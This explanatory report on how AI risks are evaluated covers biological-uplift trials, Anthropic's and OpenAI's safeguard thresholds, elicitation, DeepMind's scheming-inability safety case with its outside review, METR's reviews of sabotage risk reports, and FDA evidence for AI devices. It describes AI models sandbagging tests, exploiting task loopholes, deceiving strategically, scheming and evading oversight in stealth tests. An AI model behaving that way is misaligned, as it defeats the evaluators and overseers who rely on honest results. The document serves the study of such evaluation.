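A model that answers questions well may still produce a bad plan, and an untrained person may fail to carry out a good one. Even someone who succeeds in the laboratory may lack the materials or the intent to do harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough idea of how much laboratory success would raise the risk of actual harm. Its forecasters thought that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is informed opinion, since there are no data to check it against.

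### The release of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the protections it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy also requires them when the company hasn't yet determined that a model is far enough below that level of capability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that this second condition applied to Opus 4.

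The evidence was mixed:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable, 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
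| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Expert red-teaming | None | Substantially higher risk in parts of the process |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic considered the ratio between the two scores, 2.53, too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. That was sensible with groups this small, because the ratio would have been 3.15 if the internet-only group had averaged 20% instead of 25%.

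This trial could not have reached the upper threshold of five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high.

The virology questions could no longer help rule out danger. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released without the stricter protections, had already beaten the experts' average. A model that scores far below experts probably can't replace one, but a model that scores above them may or may not be able to guide a novice.

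Under ASL-3, separate AI models called classifiers read what users send and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft of the model. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, but wanted to "bias towards caution" when in doubt. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed Opus 4 didn't need them.

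### How developers decide in 2026

Several other companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices, according to Bengio and colleagues. The same reasoning now covers more powerful models and other dangers.

Anthropic currently uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic training make a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says it is hard to be fully confident that any model reaches CB-1, so the company "conservatively" treats its recent models as if they do. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because the model produces few new ideas and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch, but it still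 applied extra restrictions on biology research. In June, Anthropic had said that the same judgment was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology questions where experts average 22.1%, so that test can no longer provide reassurance. A critique by MCNAIR points out that most of the CB-2 judgment depends on people finding the model's advice inadequate. People disagree about that. On a scale of 0 to 4, two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1's help a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a 0.

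One exercise was meant to measure more directly whether the model can replace specialists. Five teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists, and the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from the teams with specialists. That is some evidence that the model narrows the gap between specialists and generalists, but every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how large the gap would have been without it.

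OpenAI uses a similar rule for cyberattacks. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities, the highest level in its framework. The following month it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach that level, strengthened the protections and released it. At both companies, reaching a threshold has led to stronger safeguards rather than a canceled release. Anthropic also varies the safeguards by customer. Its Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for Mythos.

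### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on practical work comes from a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It ran from June to August 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

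Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks, including three core ones, modeled on the process of producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers had preregistered the main outcome.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

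Other results leaned slightly in AI's favor. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

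Models from the same period had looked much more dangerous on written and computer-based tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices did biology problems on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert comparison.

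The two studies measured different things, so their results can both be right. Zhang and colleagues scored written answers and computer work, where a model can supply most of what a person needs. A novice in a laboratory also has to handle equipment and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

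A result is statistically significant when it would be unlikely if the treatment had no effect. A small trial can easily miss a real effect. The researchers planned this one expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The confidence interval is more informative than the lack of significance. It runs from a ratio of 0.24 to 2.62, which corresponds to success rates of 1.6% to 17% with AI if 6.6% of novices succeed without it. The results are compatible with AI being a serious hindrance, a substantial help or anything in between.

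The trial still provides some evidence against a large effect. The counts of four and five successes are about 0.42 times as probable if AI doubles the odds of success as if it makes no difference, and 0.16 times as probable if AI triples them. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at about 30%. Active Site's summary of its trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about right.

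To show that a model gives no material help, testers need to choose the largest effect they could tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. Anthropic's limit of 2.8 is one candidate. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval, 2.62, is just below that limit, which suggests that the protections on Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, may not have been necessary. But Anthropic applied the limit to written plans, and the trial's researchers hadn't adopted it as their criterion.

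Some developers still confuse the two claims. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam, the company's new model, was more helpful to novices in planning than Kimi K3, an existing model. The report acknowledges that the result wasn't significant and that one participant was an extreme outlier, but concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A comparison of two models can't support that conclusion, because they would also score about the same if both helped a great deal.

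### What newer models change

The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The trial provided materials and equipment, and participants never had to combine the tasks into a complete project. A real attacker would have to obtain the supplies and complete the whole project, but might also keep trying for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

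A later study of the participants' conversations gives a specific reason to expect more help from newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, looked at one task that only 12 of the 77 people with AI completed. The original analysis had suggested that 56 of the 77 got through the planning stage, so most seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make some of those mistakes.

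Of those 29 people, 12 (41%) succeeded. Others given better advice might not do as well, since the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. But practical skill was probably a smaller barrier than the headline result implied.

Timing makes this hard to fix. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to a post by one of the trial's senior authors (METR, 2026). The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests done for each model. Some models would then be on the market for months before a trial covered them, which METR considers tolerable only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards after release.

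### Elicitation: giving the model a fair chance to be dangerous

A model's score on a dangerous-capability test also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out its strongest performance. If testers give it too few tools, too little time or poor instructions, it will look safer than it is. Deliberate underperformance by the model is a separate problem.

The UK's AI Security Institute measured the effect of time in simulated cyberattacks by limiting how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, each attempt could use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the model's ability to carry out these attacks.

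OpenAI drew a general rule from such results in its May 2026 guidance on outside evaluations. Testers should report a score as a lower bound if they have pushed the model as far as they feasibly can and its performance is still improving. OpenAI also asks them to describe the tools, budget and surrounding software, which can affect whether an ability appears at all. GPT-5.5, for example, did better in long simulated cyberattacks when the software condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it.

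Suppose a developer considers a model safe if it can complete fewer than 50% of some set of tasks, and it completes 40% in testing. If that score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, the developer hasn't shown that the model is below the threshold.

Low success rates can be misleading too. If an attack works once in 20 attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker can expect to pay about $1,000 per success. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where testers can measure it.

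Putting more effort into a test doesn't always make its result more accurate. Testers can overstate the danger if they allow an attacker far more resources than any real one would have, or if they overlook cheating by the model. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When METR discounted successes that came from exploiting loopholes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

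In biology, testers usually work with the safeguards removed, but the results of trials with people also depend on how well the participants use the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the novices they were assisting, much as chatbots outperformed their users in the Oxford medical study. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work. That might have held them back, although people who uploaded more photos or used the models more weren't significantly more successful at growing cells. An attacker with months to practice might do better than either group of novices, so these trials may also understate what the models make possible.

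### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Either the developer must show that a model is safe enough to release without special protections, or whoever wants restrictions must first show that it is dangerous.

The main argument for putting the burden on developers is the size of the possible harm. Suppose a filter blocks research worth 1 unit to society, and would prevent half the harm from a catastrophe that does 10,000 units of damage. The filter is worth having if the chance that the model would otherwise enable the catastrophe is above 1 in 5,000. No trial of 153 people could rule out a risk that small. Developers also control access to the models, profit from releasing them and can best afford the tests. And safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for proof of danger will not have them ready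 when it needs them.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The laboratory trial weakens that claim for novices but provides little evidence about people with training. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The company's account is evidence that there is concerning use for safeguards to block, although use that could support weapons development is still far from producing a weapon.

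The opposing argument is that nobody can prove a model harmless, so if "cannot rule out" is enough to justify restrictions, almost every capable model will qualify and the test will no longer affect the decision. The restrictions also hinder legitimate research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. So Anthropic itself later judged that most of the original blocks weren't worth the false alarms they caused. Virology and toxicology remained restricted, and those fields include people working on vaccines and antidotes.

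Critics can also argue that restricting one model achieves little if an attacker can use another. This is a fair point when the model adds nothing to what is already available, but it is weaker as a general defense because every developer could point to the others' models.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed. The filter calculation illustrates the first danger, since a harm of 10,000 units can make almost any minor precaution seem justified, even one that doesn't work. A developer that relies on a filter therefore needs good evidence that attackers can't get past it.

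The case for putting the burden on developers is strongest when the precaution sacrifices little and can be reversed, as it was for Opus 4. Anthropic still released the model and could loosen the filter later. Keeping a model off the market needs more evidence. In the example, if withholding the model meant a loss of 200 units and prevented all of the harm, it would be better than the filter only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 4%. An open-weight release deserves a stricter standard than a hosted service because the developer could not undo the release if a later trial showed danger.

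A precaution adopted under uncertainty also needs a condition for ending it. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card, once safeguards are in place, the company may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. That saves effort but reduces the pressure to find out whether the safeguards are needed. Developers could instead announce which result would lead them to relax the safeguards, such as a laboratory trial whose upper confidence limit is below 2.8. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of novices succeeded, a trial would need about 210 people in each group for an 80% chance of meeting that standard. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, so at the same cost per person, the larger trial would cost about $5 million.

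## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

In May 2025, Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger. The same month, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers don't share.

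A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in Phoenix. Its evidence is a count of miles and crashes. The argument explains why that count supports the claim, for example because the figure for human drivers comes from the same streets. A defeater is a doubt that would overturn the claim if correct, such as the possibility that the company has changed the software since the count. The company has to answer each defeater, or say how much risk remains and why it is acceptable.

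### How the argument works

DeepMind restates its reasoning in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A scheming model could do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or the decisions of people who rely on it. For any of these, it would need two abilities. One is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. The other is stealth, the ability to get around oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. If *H* is severe harm by scheming, *S* is that level of stealth and *A* is that level of awareness, the argument runs:

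$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A, \qquad \text{therefore } \lnot H$$

The logic is valid. DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of the two abilities, which is much easier than proving what goals the model has.

That gives the case some redundancy, but how much depends on whether the two sets of tests could be wrong for the same reason. If there is a 10% chance that the model has each ability despite its test results, and the errors are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. If one cause could make both sets of tests wrong, the chance could be as high as 10%. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during testing, is such a cause. The model would have to recognize the tests and keep the testers from noticing, which would take a good deal of both abilities.

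The case can also be no stronger than its first premise, that severe harm requires both abilities. If that premise is only 80% likely to be true, even perfect tests would give the case at most 80% support.

### The tests

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent and can resolve more tickets by breaking rules that a separate system checks from time to time. In one awareness test, the model can finish its task only if it detects that its own settings limit the length of its answers.

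Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the 11 awareness tests, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth tests and three of the 11 awareness tests. The newer model did about as well as the older one overall and improved on a couple of awareness tests.

### What the reviewers objected to

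In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

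Robin Bloomfield helped develop the method that the review applied. Some of the review's objections are about departures from the method's format, but others would matter under any method.

The most basic objection is that the case never defines severe harm. In a separate paper, DeepMind had described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers couldn't test a claim with no threshold, so they set their own at a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

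The main claim is also broader than the argument for it. DeepMind claims in its diagram that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the text, it argues only about harm through scheming, and in the summary it uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". A reader who saw only the diagram could think the case also covers accidents and misuse.

The safety case also doesn't describe the deployment. DeepMind wrote that the case covers internal use, which could mean use by DeepMind's own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who maintain Search, Android and Chrome. It didn't specify which tools the model would have or who would check its work. Barrett and colleagues identified 11 components in the system such a case would need to cover, including stored memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests mainly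 examined one of these, the model itself. But the other components can supply what the model lacks. For example, a model that can't work out where it is running may be given that information in its instructions.

DeepMind's safety case did not define the harm or describe the deployment, so DeepMind had no basis for analyzing how critical the system is, meaning how bad a failure could be, how many people it could affect and how easily someone could stop it. In other industries, that analysis determines how much evidence a safety case needs. The reviewers did their own analysis and concluded that the system was highly critical.

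They then asked how strongly the tests supported DeepMind's claims:

| Claim | Support for it on stealth | Support for it on awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

They considered putting likelihood ratios on these judgments but decided that the numbers would be too subjective.

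Nine of the 11 awareness tests are versions of the same task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it gives up easily, uses tools badly, or doesn't act on what it notices about its situation. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that tests of behavior can't, by themselves, give enough assurance for a decision this critical. That standard would disqualify most of the evidence that AI developers now rely on. Tests can still support a claim of inability when a model fails by a wide margin after testers have done all they can to help it. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests, so it didn't fail by a wide margin. DeepMind compared the model's results with those of humans but warned readers to take the human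 figures "with a pinch of salt".

DeepMind had listed sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as something that could undermine its safety case, but the reviewers found no attempt to rule it out. DeepMind did look for sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro, using automated checks and reading transcripts. It found several cases in which the model clearly recognized that the setting was artificial, but none in which the model underperformed on purpose. This only partly addresses the concern, because underperformance may leave no trace in a transcript.

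Finally, the case could stop being valid without anyone noticing. DeepMind expected it to hold for immediate successors released within four months, but didn't say what result would invalidate it sooner. The company was also working to improve its models' ability to plan and understand their surroundings, because customers want those abilities. Progress on them would gradually undermine the case.

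### Whether severe harm needs great stealth

DeepMind justified requiring such a high level of stealth by analogy with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. The diagram contains a stronger version of the premise, "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and refers to threat modeling and examples to support it, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph.

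They looked for counterexamples and found two clear ones. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In both cases, a harmful change reached an important system without any need for stealth, because the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

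Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's met it. That one counterexample is enough to refute the premise, which uses the word "cannot".

The changes behind both accidents would have passed review just as easily if their authors had intended the damage, so the accidents are relevant to DeepMind's argument, which concerns a model that does harm on purpose. They don't show that a saboteur could find such gaps reliably. Companies approve huge numbers of changes and very few end in disaster, so ordinary oversight may still stop most attempts. It is reasonable to assume that ordinary oversight usually prevents severe harm, but that doesn't support the conclusion that a model *could not* cause it.

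The analogy may also overstate how well people can oversee AI. DeepMind's own list of defeaters includes the possibilities that AI systems act too fast for people to follow, have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee does, and receive weaker oversight because checking their work is expensive. In one of DeepMind's stealth tests, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time.

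The premise about awareness has better support. The reviewers read the papers DeepMind cited and found support for the claim that a model needs some awareness of its situation to scheme deliberately. But none of the papers establishes how much awareness would be dangerous, so they don't support the level DeepMind chose.

### Research paper or basis for release

Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standards they would use for one that supports a deployment decision, and they acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether this one did. If it was only research, several of their objections are too demanding, because a paper that proposes a new kind of argument doesn't need a hazard log or a description of every team that will use the model.

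The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy on severe risks, describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and sets no risk acceptance criteria for them. But *Gemini 2.5* lists the stealth and awareness results alongside those for weapons and cyberattacks, and concludes from all of them that the model is unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm.

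The argument clearly had some influence on the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind agreed that this could affect users, but judged it "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm" because the model lacked enough stealth and situational awareness. Its tests of those two abilities were exploratory, and the company says in the same document that it attaches no risk acceptance criteria to them.

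This reasoning has since taken on a more formal role. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, ten days before the review's date, introduced a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches it gets periodic assessments of the risk from misalignment. A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as acceptable to deploy, so a model wrongly judged to lack these abilities would miss those assessments. The framework requires a safety case only at its higher, "critical" levels.

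As models gain these abilities, developers will need evidence about what models tend to do as well as what they can do. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated tester was trying to provoke them. Gemini 3 models also produced notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models did.

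DeepMind deserves credit for giving reviewers far more to criticize than a paragraph of reassurance would have. It published the argument's structure, released the tests and listed many of the defeaters itself. The reviewers called the case "unusually explicit" compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and said its gaps reflect the state of the field.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

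METR has reviewed similar arguments with much more help from the developer. In its first sabotage risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's announcement, describes the report as practice for possible future obligations.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, a critique by its own staff and written answers to questions. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. In response, Anthropic first said that its training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out suspicious thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible,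 and revised parts of the report. An outsider with only the published version could not have discovered the error.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Over successive drafts, the number of significant issues it raised fell from six to three. It still thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would have revealed misaligned reasoning, partly because the model might recognize a test without writing that down.

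METR followed in March with its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. The review has two versions because Anthropic revised its report in response. According to METR, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some answers resolved METR's objections. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed that one experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems.

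The reviewers also checked how Anthropic had ruled out dangerous levels of autonomy, mainly through a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first said this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have had good reasons, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could have pressured them.

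METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) had a stronger reservation in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. From the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the release, including METR's own tests.

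A developer can therefore be right about a model and still have a poor argument. This is little help to someone deciding whether to release the model, because they don't yet have the later evidence. A few weeks without an incident are also weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

### What outside reviewers need to see

DeepMind could easily have provided much of the information its outside reviewers lacked, and it was hardly secret: which decision the safety case supports, which model version it covers, who will use the model and with what tools, and what would invalidate the case. Barrett and colleagues also ask developers to name the weakest parts of their own argument so that reviewers can start there.

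To judge the tests, reviewers need the prompts, the pass marks and the reasons for them, the steps taken against sandbagging, and a sample of transcripts. Ideally, they would also rerun some tests. When details must stay confidential, Barrett and colleagues recommend that the developer disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers. METR did this kind of checking for the Opus 4.6 report, reading all five redacted passages and telling the public that they had little influence on its conclusions.

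Only the developer's staff know certain facts, such as how training treated the model's written reasoning. METR's checklist is a good way to learn them, particularly when reviewers can compare the official answers with what employees say. METR found no substantial inconsistencies in the 2025 review, but this is weak confirmation because it managed to interview only one employee, who had volunteered.

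Reviewers can also lose some independence in exchange for access. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of its Opus 4.6 review. METR reports that the only change was to reword one minor point, and it wants future agreements to cover only redactions. The DeepMind reviewers saw far less but didn't need permission to publish. Reviewers should have the access METR had without being subject to a veto, because a company could use one to block a critical review without readers knowing.

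Reviewing one model at a time may also be too narrow when developers use AI agents internally before any release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of internal AI agents in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In June, METR (2026) wrote that, for misalignment, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing a single model when it goes public. The DeepMind case was about internal use, so periodic company-wide assessments would suit it better than a review tied to a launch.

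Reviews also have to arrive while they can still affect a decision. The review of DeepMind's case came out 11 months after the paper, and METR's came after the models were public. The work needn't take that long. A day a week for three months is about 13 working days per reviewer, and METR sent Anthropic a draft on Opus 4.6 two weeks after receiving the report. But no one is required to request a review. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request a review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

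## Laws and engineering standards: how much evidence they require

A drug company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined its trials and approved the drug. The rule dates from the disaster caused by thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and that many pregnant women took for nausea. It damaged the limbs and organs of more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Few of them were American, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data until the company withdrew its application.

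Before 1962, a US company had to submit evidence that a drug was safe, but it could start selling if the FDA didn't object in time. That year Congress began requiring the agency's explicit approval, along with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. A controlled study compares treated patients with similar patients who didn't get the drug, so the company can't credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. The FDA long interpreted "substantial evidence" to mean two trials, though since 1997 the law has let it accept one with supporting evidence.

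### How AI devices reach the US market

Most AI medical devices reach the market by a much easier route, 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared because it was similar to an older device, so a chain of clearances can run for decades without a clinical trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that the FDA allowed onto the market between 1995 and 2023. Of these, 668 went through 510(k) and only three through premarket approval, which is for the riskiest devices and requires clinical evidence. A randomized trial was reported for six of the 691 devices.

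Manufacturers usually test their devices, but mostly on stored data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that manufacturers reported an analysis of past clinical data for 68.6% of the AI devices it covered and a formal trial for 8.6%. For the other 22.8%, they reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to the predicate device.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025:

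| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Even 34 may be too high a count, because the paper's breakdown classes four of the trials as retrospective. Manufacturers sponsored 32 of the 34, and 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate as their main outcome.

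The search probably missed some evidence too. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, which are unlikely to mention trials that independent researchers ran after clearance. But even if ten times as many devices had been tested on patient outcomes, the share would still be about 2%.

It is harder to say how bad this is. The paper doesn't compare AI devices with devices that don't use AI, so the gap may be a feature of device regulation in general. The contrast with drugs is also weaker than it looks, because the FDA approves many drugs based on surrogate measures such as tumor shrinkage. Some devices don't need an outcome trial. If software measures the volume of a heart chamber and a cardiologist can check the measurement, a good accuracy study may be enough. Accuracy is much weaker evidence for a device that changes who gets treated,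 as the sepsis alarm showed. Epic released that alarm without FDA clearance, so stricter clearance rules would not have applied to it.

### A trial with 106,000 women

Radiologists in Sweden have shown that AI can be tested on a very large scale. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening methods between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. For the other half, software first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones, aided by the software's markings.

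In a cancer screening trial, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't automatically a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a scan that looked clear. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

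The researchers had decided beforehand that AI-supported reading would be acceptable if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. The confidence interval doesn't show that AI reduces these cancers, but it does rule out an increase that large. The trials of AI and biological weapons described earlier did not meet this standard.

The MASAI trial was practical because Sweden already invites women for screening and records their cancers, so the researchers only had to change who read the scans. Few other AI devices enter a system that organized. The trial also tested one product in one country, and it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years.

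One fair objection to trials like this is that they are slow. The interval cancer results came out in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman joined. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a manufacturer may have replaced the software by the time a trial ends. They propose gathering the evidence in three stages: tests on varied stored data before clearance, a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centers afterwards.

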